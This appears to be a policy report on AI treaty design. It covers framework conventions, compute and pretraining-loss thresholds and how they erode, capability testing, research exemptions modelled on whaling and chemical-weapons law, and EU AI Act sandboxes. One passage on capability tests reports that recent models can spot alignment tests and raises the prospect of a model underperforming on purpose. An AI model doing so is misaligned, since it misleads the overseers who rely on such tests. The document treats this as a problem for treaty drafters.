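A framework convention sets aims, general duties and regular meetings, and leaves firm limits to later agreements called protocols. The 1985 Vienna Convention on ozone committed its parties to research and cooperation, and they agreed on limits two and a half years later in the Montreal Protocol. The alternative is to restrict first and decide later how to loosen the restrictions. The International Whaling Commission did this in 1982, when its members voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. They planned to reconsider it by 1990, and it is still in force.

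*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) argues for a framework convention on AI. Rivals that cannot agree on limits may still agree on vague duties, which would keep them in one regime. Otherwise, the United States and its allies might conclude one treaty on model safety, while a group around China might conclude another on sharing the benefits. States could settle the details later, when scientists know more. A hurried treaty could lock in poor rules for decades, because states seldom manage to amend multilateral treaties.

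Villalobos and Maas call this preserving option value, which is only partly right. A framework convention keeps open the option of writing a better rule later, but not the option of preventing harm, because development continues during the talks. The planner in Arrow and Fisher's wilderness example delays the irreversible step, whereas states under a framework convention delay the restriction.

The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück raises a different objection, which Villalobos and Maas accept as serious. States settle for a framework when they are deadlocked, so the protocol that sets real limits is likely to be slow as well. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Cartagena Protocol 10 years after the biodiversity convention. Meanwhile, governments that would rather do little can treat the framework's vague duties as their only obligations. Ozone was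 the exception, as its protocol took effect four months after its convention. It helped that British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole two months after governments adopted the convention.

Even the ozone timetable would be slow for AI. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, presents the evaluation group METR's estimates of how long a human programmer would need for the programming tasks that models can complete. The estimates rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in just under three years.

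Starting with a framework suits a technology that changes slowly or does its damage gradually, because the evidence arrives while states can still act on it. If a technology could do irreversible harm before a protocol took effect, it is better to start with a restriction. The main danger of a restriction is that a temporary rule becomes permanent because nobody agreed beforehand what would end it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 article by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests a way to avoid this. Developers would agree on both a limit and the concrete advance in monitoring AI behaviour that would let them go past it.

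Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid. Where states already agree, the convention would contain firm, verified obligations from the start. For other issues, it would list the protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste has some of this structure, since it sets detailed rules on transport in the treaty itself and leaves liability to a protocol.

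The hybrid answers Matz-Lück's objection only if states agree on the dangerous issues. Villalobos and Maas rely partly on UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but a government can vote for those words without accepting any particular limit. For a fast-moving technology, a drafter would do better to include a provisional limit, even a crude one, in the first agreement and leave the rest to protocols.

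### What makes a threshold work

A threshold is measurable if two competent people would get the same number. It is checkable if an outsider can get that number without trusting the developer. It is hard to evade if there is no easy way to lower the number without also lowering the danger.

Compute is measurable once the treaty specifies what to count, but experts disagree about what that should include. Some would count only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Others would also count later training and the compute a model uses when it runs. Leaving these out gives developers a reason to shift compute to them.

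Checking is harder than the physical nature of chips suggests, because companies usually keep their compute figures secret. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said that outsiders had generally overestimated the models' training compute. He also said that a threshold of 10²⁶, which Anthropic had earlier backed as a starting point, could miss capable models, and that the company had been proposing 10²⁵ since June.

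### How a compute cap erodes

That disclosure is an example of a general problem. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute, so a fixed compute cap allows better results every year. If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years a run of *C* operations will achieve what would have taken *C* × *g*ᵗ operations at the start.

If efficiency triples each year, then after three years a cap of 10²⁴ operations allows what originally took 27 times as many, or 2.7 × 10²⁵. To keep the limit as strict as it was at the start, the parties would have to lower the cap to 3.7 × 10²² by then.

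The best-documented recent figure is higher, though it comes from a very small model. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers compete to train the same model to the same level of performance as fast as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have made training 33 times faster. Over roughly two years, that means training became between five and six times faster each year.

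| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a cap of 10²⁴ allows after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Cap needed after 3 years to hold the original line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 5.5 times | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 6.0 × 10²¹ |

The higher figure may well overstate the erosion, because the contest measures time, and some improvements make better use of the chips without reducing the number of operations. Tricks that work on a tiny model may also fail on a large one. Estimates for frontier models are mostly guesses. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, puts the gain from methods that became available in 2026 at about threefold. A drafter could plan for a threefold gain and check that the treaty would still work with a fivefold or sixfold one.

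The rate may be rising. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, and stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser* quotes METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. AI may account for 80% of the acceleration, although METR calls that figure uncertain. If AI keeps taking over research on algorithms, a schedule of cuts based on past gains will be too slow.

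Erosion also determines how often the parties must revise the cap. Proposals range from once a year to every couple of months. If the parties revise it yearly, what the cap allows grows threefold between revisions, or 5.5-fold at the higher rate of erosion. If they revise it every two months, the growth is 20% or 33%.

Falling compute needs could undermine treaties that rely on counting chips, even if their thresholds are updated. backslashN fears that clusters too small to monitor will soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they are not already. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, and estimates that training a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations with the new methods. Inspectors could still find training runs of that size for now, but Nesov's figure will also fall as methods improve.

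### How thresholds fail

Some thresholds catch too much harmless work. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says this of Anthropic's 10²⁵ threshold. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the threshold is about one-hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models, and Sacks argues that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. McCandlish's disclosure weakens the comparison with leading models, since most of the year's Claude models would be less than ten times above the threshold.

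Sacks makes a better point in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), where he warns that the bill will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary products cross a fixed compute threshold. Meanwhile, better algorithms let dangerous models stay below it, so the same threshold can become both too strict and too lax.

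The sign of this failure is that reviewers clear almost everything they examine, and more and more of it comes from firms far behind the frontier. False alarms alone don't make a threshold bad. In the worked example, six in seven alarms were false, but the trial was still worthwhile. The burden of each false alarm is what matters, so a low threshold is easier to defend if crossing it means registering and taking a test than if it means stopping work.

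Other thresholds fail because developers design around them. Pachocki's proposed limit is a good case to examine because it would use pretraining loss, which avoids the erosion of compute caps. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and a more efficient algorithm lowers it. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers it a better guide than compute alone. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and the models began producing major results in mathematics at about 0.76.

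In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

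| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also objects, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), that developers could respond by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong, at almost no cost. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning. If they did, the limit would increase the danger it was meant to control, because Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions.

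Regulators can watch for capability rising while the measured quantity stays flat, models clustering just below the threshold, and spending shifting to whatever the rule does not count. Pachocki concedes that loss does not capture advances outside pretraining, and that companies' figures are hard to compare because they test on different data. Kaplan would keep loss as one of several measures, alongside general capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

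The remaining failure is a threshold that nobody can revise in time. If the number is in the treaty's text and every change needs ratification, the delay can be as long as the Cartagena Protocol's, more than three and a half years. Over that period, a threefold yearly gain compounds to about 50-fold, and a 5.5-fold gain to about 400-fold or more. The EU's AI Act avoids this by letting officials update its compute threshold. An early sign of this problem is that every delegation agrees the number is out of date but none can say who may change it.

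There may be little warning before new AI abilities appear. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one. But the new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that two years of delayed research and larger training runs simply arrived together.

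### Lines based on capability

A capability threshold avoids most of these problems in principle. If the rule applies to any model that can do a certain dangerous thing, it doesn't matter how much compute the developer used or when in training the ability appeared. The threshold doesn't become less effective as algorithms improve, and harmless models of any size remain unrestricted.

The difficulty is measuring what a model can do. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, leaving too few to show where its ability ended. Results also depend on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of progress and found no acceleration on one of them, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. A treaty would have to specify the test conditions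 as precisely as the limit.

Tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in messy real work. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 of capability. Recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake. If such a model underperformed on purpose, Righetti's point, that failing a test suggests a model is safe, would no longer hold.

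Capability tests also come late, because a model must exist before it can be tested, and by then someone could steal it or lose control of it. Compute is a poor measure of danger but is available before training, so the two work better together than alone. A low compute threshold can determine which developers must notify an inspector and test their models during and after training. The test results can then determine whether those developers may continue.

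The treaty still has to specify what happens when a result is unclear. If the threshold were 24 hours, it would fall within METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6. The treaty could count the upper end of the interval, which would stop the model until its developer produced a more precise measurement, or the lower end, which would allow the model until a regulator produced one.

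## Writing the treaty's research exemption

A research exemption allows experiments that could show whether a ban is justified, but it also gives anyone who wants to continue the banned activity a reason to call it research.

An exemption can limit this with seven kinds of clause, which name the permitted purposes, cap the scale, settle who grants permits, require notice to other states, provide for inspection, require publication, and bar commercial gain. The table compares four exemptions, from the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997; the London Protocol of 1996, which controls dumping at sea; the whaling convention of 1946; and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The London Protocol's exemption concerns ocean fertilization, the practice of adding nutrients such as iron to seawater so that plankton grow and take up carbon dioxide.

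| Clause | Chemical weapons | Ocean fertilization | Whaling | Peaceful nuclear explosions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals, protection | Legitimate scientific research, with criteria | "Scientific research", undefined | "Peaceful applications", undefined |
| Ceiling | 1 tonne per state | None fixed, but applicants must justify the scale | None | None |
| Who permits | The state, within the treaty's limits | The state, after a set assessment | The state alone | An international body |
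| Notice | 180 days for a new facility | To the secretariat and affected countries | Proposed permits go to the whaling commission for comment | Left to later agreements |
| Inspection | On site, by international inspectors | None, but reports on monitoring | None by outsiders | International observation |
| Publication | Yearly declarations to the inspectorate | Peer-reviewed papers and public data | Yearly results to the commission, where practicable | None |
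| Commercial gain | Allowed | None directly from the experiment | Allowed | Suppliers may not charge for research costs |

### Permitted purposes

A purpose clause works best when research looks different from the forbidden activity, which is not the case with nuclear explosives. In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig canals and release natural gas from rock. The United States set off 27 such explosions before ending its programme in 1977, and the Soviet Union set off more than 100 by 1988.

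Article V of the NPT promised states without nuclear weapons a share in any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. Because a device for digging a canal could also destroy a city, the treaty forbids those states to make or acquire any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose. A state that already had nuclear weapons would carry out the explosions for them, under international observation and through an international body.

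The exemption was carefully written, but it bound only the treaty's parties, and India had not joined. On 18 May 1974, Indian scientists exploded a nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran, and the government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not settle whether an explosion could be peaceful. Canada had warned in 1971 that an explosion would make it reconsider its cooperation. India could reply that the two superpowers were also setting off explosions they called peaceful. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, acknowledged that the device was a bomb.

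Afterwards, the main exporters of nuclear technology stopped relying on the word "peaceful" and adopted guidelines that required buyers to promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosive. No state ever obtained a peaceful nuclear explosion under Article V of the NPT. In 2000 the NPT's parties agreed to interpret Article V in light of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion but has not taken effect. Under that treaty, a review conference could reconsider peaceful explosions only by consensus.

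A statement of purpose is weak protection when the research produces what the treaty is meant to keep out of use. An AI model that a laboratory trains for a safety study, for example, could also be sold. In such cases, the exemption needs limits that inspectors can check without knowing anyone's intentions.

### A ceiling on scale

Chemical weapons pose nearly the same problem, since a gram of nerve agent for testing gas masks is the same as a gram in a shell. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous, including the nerve agents sarin and VX, which have little or no peaceful use.

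Part VI of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows a state to have Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing masks and antidotes, and only in types and amounts that those purposes justify. The state may never hold more than 1 tonne in total for these purposes, or acquire more than 1 tonne in any year. Without the yearly limit, a state could keep a large plant busy by using up each tonne before making the next.

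Production normally takes place at a single small-scale facility, with these exceptions:

| Where | For what | Yearly ceiling | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single small-scale facility | All four purposes | Only the state's overall limit of 1 tonne | Yes |
| One other facility | Protection | 10 kg | Yes |
| Further facilities | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | 10 kg each | Yes |
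| Laboratories | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | Less than 100 g each | No |

The annex also limits the equipment at the single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The production lines must not be set up to run continuously.

#### Declaration and inspection

A government that wants to open such a facility must give the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) its exact location, an inventory of the equipment and detailed diagrams at least 180 days before work starts. It must also sign an agreement with the OPCW on inspection procedures. Inspectors then visit to check the description, including the size of the vessels.

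After that, the government files two declarations a year. At least 90 days before the year begins, it forecasts what the facility will make, how much and why. Within 90 days after the year ends, it reports what the facility made and by which methods, the raw materials it used, and how much it consumed, sent elsewhere and stored. Inspectors can compare the forecast, the report and what they find on site. They may also install monitoring instruments there.

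States can send these chemicals only to other parties, which may not pass them on. Both governments must notify the OPCW 30 days beforehand. The parties later dropped the 30-day wait for transfers of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical or diagnostic work. Because the amounts are so small and governments must still give notice by the time of the transfer, this change adds almost no security risk.

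#### Why the ceiling exposes cheating

The United States declared a stockpile of about 28,000 tonnes when it joined the convention, and Russia declared about 40,000. An army that wanted even a small fraction of either stockpile would have to far exceed the 1-tonne limit, so inspectors who found 20 tonnes would not have to decide whether the owner meant to use it for research.

The equipment limits work in the same way. Even if every vessel were full of finished agent, 500 litres would hold roughly half a tonne, so an arsenal of 1,000 tonnes would take about 2,000 batches. To build one faster, a government would need larger vessels or a second plant, and either would break the rules before production began. An undeclared plant making more than 100 grams a year is also a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

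The limits do less to prevent small attacks. In 1995 members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway with a few litres of impure sarin. A thousand of the laboratories that need not declare anything could also make almost 100 kilograms a year between them. That amount would count toward the state's one-tonne limit, but inspectors would have no routine way of finding it.

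The ceiling also applies only to listed chemicals. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), the parties first changed the schedules in 2019, 22 years after the convention took effect, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. They did so after attackers in Salisbury, England, used an unlisted nerve agent. Using such an agent as a weapon was already illegal, but a state could hold it without declaring it as a Schedule 1 chemical.

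A ceiling on quantity works well for chemical weapons because their military value rises with the amount. It would work less well for an infectious organism or a computer program, because a single escaped copy can multiply.

### Who grants the permit

In all the exemptions that states have used, national governments grant the permits. This does little harm under the Chemical Weapons Convention because the treaty limits each country to one tonne of the exempted chemicals. The whaling convention has no such limit. Its Article VIII allows any member government to permit the killing of whales for scientific research and to set the number and conditions itself (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2014). This whaling is exempt from the convention's other rules, including the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling.

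Iceland and Japan quickly used this exemption. Iceland killed about 90 whales a year under special permits from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). Japan withdrew its objection to the moratorium in 1985 under American pressure, but according to the Animal Welfare Institute, it then whaled under special permits from 1987 until 2019.

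Japan's catch under special permits rose abruptly after the moratorium. In the 31 years before it, Japan killed 840 whales under these permits, or about 27 a year, according to WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*. Between the moratorium and 2009, it killed 8,715 minke whales in the Antarctic alone, or about 400 a season. Its total permit catch in 2007/08, including other species and the North Pacific, was 912 whales. By 2016, the total since the moratorium was more than 15,000.

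Other states knew about the permits in advance because members must send proposed permits to the International Whaling Commission. Its scientific committee can comment on them but cannot stop a government from issuing them.

#### The test the court applied in 2014

Australia sued Japan before the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in 2010. According to ASIL's *Australia v. Japan*, Japan argued that whaling under Article VIII was entirely outside the convention and that the court had no power to judge its permits. New Zealand, which intervened, called Article VIII a limited exception. The court held that the state that permits a programme cannot decide alone whether it serves scientific research.

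In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the ICJ asked whether Japan's Antarctic programme, JARPA II, involved scientific research and whether its use of lethal methods was "for purposes of" that research. For the second question, the test was whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives. A court can apply this test without ruling on officials' motives or the importance of the science.

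JARPA II passed the first part. The court found that its activities could "broadly be characterized as scientific research", in words that ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014) reproduces. It failed the second part on several grounds:

- Japan planned to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. It killed no humpbacks, only 18 fin whales in seven seasons, and 103 minkes in one recent season. It kept the same objectives anyway, which suggested that it had never needed so many.
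- It had hardly examined whether it could use non-lethal methods instead. Australian scientists had already obtained much of the same information with satellite tags, skin samples, photographs and sound recordings, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling* describes.
- The programme had no end date, as IISD also reports.
- After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of them related to the programme's objectives.
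- Its scientists had little cooperation with other research projects.

The court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside Article VIII, according to the ICJ's press release *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014). It ordered Japan to revoke them. The court could rule only because both countries had accepted its jurisdiction, and the ruling came 27 years after the whaling began. The next year Japan withdrew its acceptance for disputes about living resources of the sea and started a new Antarctic programme that aimed to catch 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 it left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

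The test is good, but drafters should require someone to apply it before the first permit is issued. They could require applicants to state the question, explain the sample size, show why a less harmful method would not work, and name the date or result that will end the research. States will probably insist on issuing their own permits. If so, the treaty needs a fixed ceiling, an outside body that can refuse permits, or both.

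### How an applicant gets a permit for ocean fertilization

The rules on ocean fertilization are much more demanding. In 2007 the American company Planktos planned to spread iron in the Pacific and sell credits for the carbon that the plankton absorbed. In 2008 the parties to the London Protocol and its predecessor, the 1972 London Convention, responded with a resolution. As Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) explains, they agreed that both treaties cover ocean fertilization, that research may go ahead if it meets certain requirements, and that states should treat any other fertilization as dumping and not allow it.

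This left open what counted as research. The parties answered in 2010 with an assessment framework, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency that hosts their meetings, published in IMO's *Resolution LC-LP.2(2010)* (2010). Suppose that a university team wants to spread iron over a patch of open ocean. It would go through these steps:

1. **Finding the right government.** The ship, its port, the funding and the scientists may involve several countries, so their governments consult on which will take the lead. If the site is in one party's waters, that party does.
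2. **Initial assessment.** The team must show that its experiment will add to scientific knowledge and that no other method would give the results. It must accept peer review and commit itself to publishing. Economic interests may not influence the work, and nobody may make a direct financial gain from it. A proposal that fails any of these criteria stops here until the team revises it. When the assessment is complete, the government informs the treaties' secretariat.
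3. **Environmental assessment.** The team names its funders and describes the site, the amount of iron and where it will go. It also writes an "impact hypothesis", a short statement of the effects it expects. For each part of the ecosystem at risk, it estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely, and lists what it doesn't know.
4. **Plans for things going wrong.** The team proposes ways to reduce the risk, such as avoiding certain seasons or places, and a plan for what to do if monitoring shows that the impact hypothesis was wrong. The plan may include stopping.
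5. **Consultation.** The government notifies countries that the experiment could affect and should seek the consent of those with jurisdiction or interests in the region.
6. **Decision.** The government approves the proposal, rejects it or asks for changes. If the uncertainty is unacceptably high, it should not approve. An approval covers only a defined period and region, and the government should publish the assessment with it.
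7. **Monitoring.** The team reports any impacts through the secretariat. The government can use the results to change or revoke the approval.

Under IMO's *Assessment Framework*, governments should assess every experiment, however small, and may not create their own exemptions for small ones. Smaller experiments need less information but still go through every step. This is stricter than the chemical weapons rules, which exempt laboratories making less than 100 grams. Having no minimum size prevents a company from splitting a large project into many exempt pieces, but it also means a good deal of paperwork for a harmless trial.

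#### From resolution to amendment

Neither resolution is legally binding. In July 2012, when Canada was already a party to the Protocol, a Canadian company spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate off British Columbia without going through the assessment. The company hoped to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits.

The parties adopted a binding version in October 2013. Under the amendment in IMO's *Resolution LP.4(8)* (2013), states must forbid all ocean fertilization unless they assess it as legitimate research and issue a permit. The application process is much the same, but several recommendations become duties. A government must refuse a permit if the applicant describes the activity too poorly to assess, or if there is too little information to determine the likely effects. Missing evidence therefore counts against the applicant, as it does under strong versions of the precautionary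 principle. Governments should also consider advice from independent international experts and review permits at regular intervals.

The amendment defines marine geoengineering as any deliberate intervention in the sea that could cause harm, but its rules apply only to listed activities. So far the list contains only ocean fertilization, and the parties can add other techniques without rewriting the permit system.

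The amendment has not taken effect because two thirds of the Protocol's parties must accept it. The *Feeder Report 2026* (2026) from OSPAR, the commission that protects the north-east Atlantic, counted 56 parties in November 2025, so 38 must accept. OSPAR reports that nine states have ratified the amendment, and IMO's *Marine geoengineering* names them as Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. At nine states in 13 years, the 29 more needed would take about another 40 years.

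Some governments have acted before the amendment enters into force. The Netherlands put it into national law in 2018. Germany forbids all marine geoengineering except research on ocean fertilization, although OSPAR notes that Germany is revising its law to allow research on other techniques. In 2025 the parties drew up a plan to increase ratifications, according to an IMO statement.

They have made faster progress with guidance. PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026) reports that, at a meeting in London from 5 to 9 October 2026, they adopted frameworks for assessing research on ocean fertilization, ocean alkalinity enhancement (adding alkaline substances so that seawater absorbs more carbon dioxide), and sinking plant matter to store its carbon. The parties agreed that more research must be done before anyone considers moving past that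 stage. Because they adopted the frameworks by resolution, governments can use them at once, but a government that ignores them breaks no binding rule.

#### What a permit costs and what it achieves

An American trial of alkalinity enhancement shows how this kind of process works in practice. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but under its own law the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must approve such experiments. Centrum.cz's *Vědci vlili 62 500 litrů louhu do Atlantiku* reports that scientists from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution released 62,500 litres of sodium hydroxide solution about 60 kilometres off Cape Cod in 2025. For this six-hour release, the EPA accepted the scientists' complete application in May 2024 and issued the permit in April 2025, after two rounds of public comment that drew more than 250 responses.

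The team had planned to use up to four times as much, but further laboratory tests showed that the smaller dose would answer the main questions. A duty to justify scale should produce this kind of result. During the release, sensors showed that the water had become slightly more alkaline than the permit allowed, so the crew cut the flow by about half.

In its preliminary results, the team found no significant difference between plankton in the treated patch and in the surrounding water, and the patch spread much as the models had predicted. By September 2026 the team had not published how much carbon dioxide the sea absorbed. Eleven months was a long but manageable wait for a permit for a six-hour release. A similar wait would be a much bigger problem in AI, where the systems under study could be out of date before the permit arrived.

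### Commercial gain

A business that sells what research produces has a reason to continue the research after scientists have enough data. Article VIII of the whaling convention encourages such sales by requiring whalers to process the whales they kill for research as far as practicable and letting the government decide what happens to the proceeds. Japan allowed the sale of whale products from its research programmes (Animal Welfare Institute, 2018). The court held in 2014 that selling meat to fund research does not by itself disqualify a programme. It could hardly have held otherwise under that text, so drafters who want to prevent such sales need to forbid them expressly.

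The London rules forbid direct financial gain from an experiment, but they allow payment for services and later income from patents. Carbon credits are making this ban harder to maintain. OSPAR reports that the number of start-ups working on marine carbon dioxide removal roughly doubled between 2015 and 2020 and again by 2025, to more than 50. Many activities are hard to classify as either research or deployment, and some companies sell credits before they know whether their method works. A company that has already sold carbon removal needs its experiment to succeed, and may need to enlarge it to deliver what it sold.

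Banning all private money would also stop useful work, because public funding for this research is limited. A better rule would let companies pay a fixed amount for an experiment but forbid anyone to sell its output, including credits. The Chemical Weapons Convention can allow pharmaceutical companies to profit because it caps how much they can produce. Without a cap, a ban on profit becomes much more important. A company that wants to test a product on paying customers belongs in a supervised sandbox rather than under the research exemption.

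### Publication

Publication lets outsiders judge whether an experiment was worth its risk and shares the knowledge with other states. A program's publication record can also help expose sham research, as JARPA II's two papers did. The London framework therefore requires a commitment to publish papers and a plan to make data public by a stated time. Otherwise, a negative result might never appear, and another team might repeat the same risky experiment.

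Some research is dangerous to publish. For example, a government's yearly declaration on its small-scale facility includes the methods it used to make nerve agents, so the OPCW receives the declaration under confidentiality rules. A treaty on a technology of this kind could require researchers to publish their findings about risks and safeguards, and to give the dangerous details only to inspectors. It should not let the researchers alone decide which details are dangerous, since they could then hide a poor result by calling it sensitive.

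### Signs that an exemption has become a loophole

Most of these signs can have an innocent explanation when they appear alone. In the whaling case, the court relied on several together.

- **The research expanded when the ban began.** Japan's catch under special permits rose from about 27 whales a year to several hundred.
- **Nobody outside the permitting government can refuse.** Other states may receive notice and send comments, but the permits always go through.
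- **The output is for sale.** The warning is stronger if the sales pay for the programme, or if buyers have paid in advance.
- **The work misses its targets and carries on unchanged.** A scientist whose sample is far too small would normally redesign the study.
- **There is no end date, and no result would end it.** Researchers who cannot name a finding that would answer their question may not have one.
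- **There is little to read.** Compare the number of papers on the stated question with the size of the programme, and check whether any independent scientists took part.
- **Nobody tried a smaller or safer method.** The permit file should show which alternatives the applicant tested and why they failed.
- **The equipment is too large for the purpose.** A vessel of 1,000 litres is hard to explain if the laboratory needs a few grams.
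- **One project appears as several.** OSPAR warns that linked marine trials in different countries can be parts of a single global project. Small experiments that share funders, equipment or staff deserve a joint assessment, especially if each is just below a reporting limit.
- **The case for the exemption rests on a word.** If "peaceful" or "scientific" is all that separates the permitted activity from the forbidden one, the treaty needs a limit that someone can measure.

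## Running a supervised sandbox for AI products

A treaty that lets companies test products on real customers needs rules for supervising those trials. Articles 57 to 63 of the EU's AI Act offer a detailed model. They require each member state to run or share at least one AI regulatory sandbox, give small firms priority, and set conditions for testing AI on real people. On 10 November 2026 the European Commission adopted an implementing act with common rules for these sandboxes, and Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reproduces its preamble. An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), sets out the procedure article by article.

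### From application to exit

Suppose a start-up has written software that ranks emergency-room patients by urgency, which the Act lists as a high-risk use.

#### Admission

The start-up can apply if its software is not yet on the market or is about to change substantially. It may apply with a hospital. Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, the national authority must answer within three months and may charge small firms only for exceptional costs. Large companies may have to cover the actual cost of the trial. newmoney's *ΕΕ* reports that a company from outside the EU also needs a representative in the EU who takes responsibility for it in writing.

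In the draft, the authority weighs at least five criteria: why the firm needs a sandbox, how much regulators would learn, how the public would benefit, whether the proposal is mature and economically viable, and how new the system is. The final act's preamble covers much the same criteria and gives rejected applicants a right to appeal. None of the five criteria concerns how much harm the product could do. Authorities may add their own criteria, and a treaty drafter should probably add potential harm first.

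#### The sandbox plan

Once the authority has accepted the start-up, the two agree on a sandbox plan. The draft requires the plan to include:

- an end date and a timeline
- the aims of the trial and the activities it covers
- the legal requirements that the trial will examine
- whether the software uses personal data, in which case the data protection authority takes part
- safeguards against the likely risks and a procedure for reporting serious incidents, where the risks call for them
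- a separate plan for any test in real conditions

Either the regulator or the firm can propose changes to the plan, but both must agree to them. This gives the plan some of the stability of a contract. It also means a regulator who learns something worrying halfway through can't rewrite the safeguards alone, and has to persuade the firm or suspend the trial.

#### Which fines the Act lifts

A company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can normally be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small firm. Article 57(12) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, bars authorities from fining a sandbox participant for breaches of the Act if it keeps to the plan and the agreed terms and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection covers another law only if the authority in charge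 of that law helped supervise the trial and gave guidance on it.

| | Fine under the AI Act | Fine under data protection law | Compensation for people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start-up keeps to the plan and the guidance | No | No, if the data protection authority took part and gave guidance | Still owed |
| The start-up departs from the plan | Possible | Possible | Still owed |

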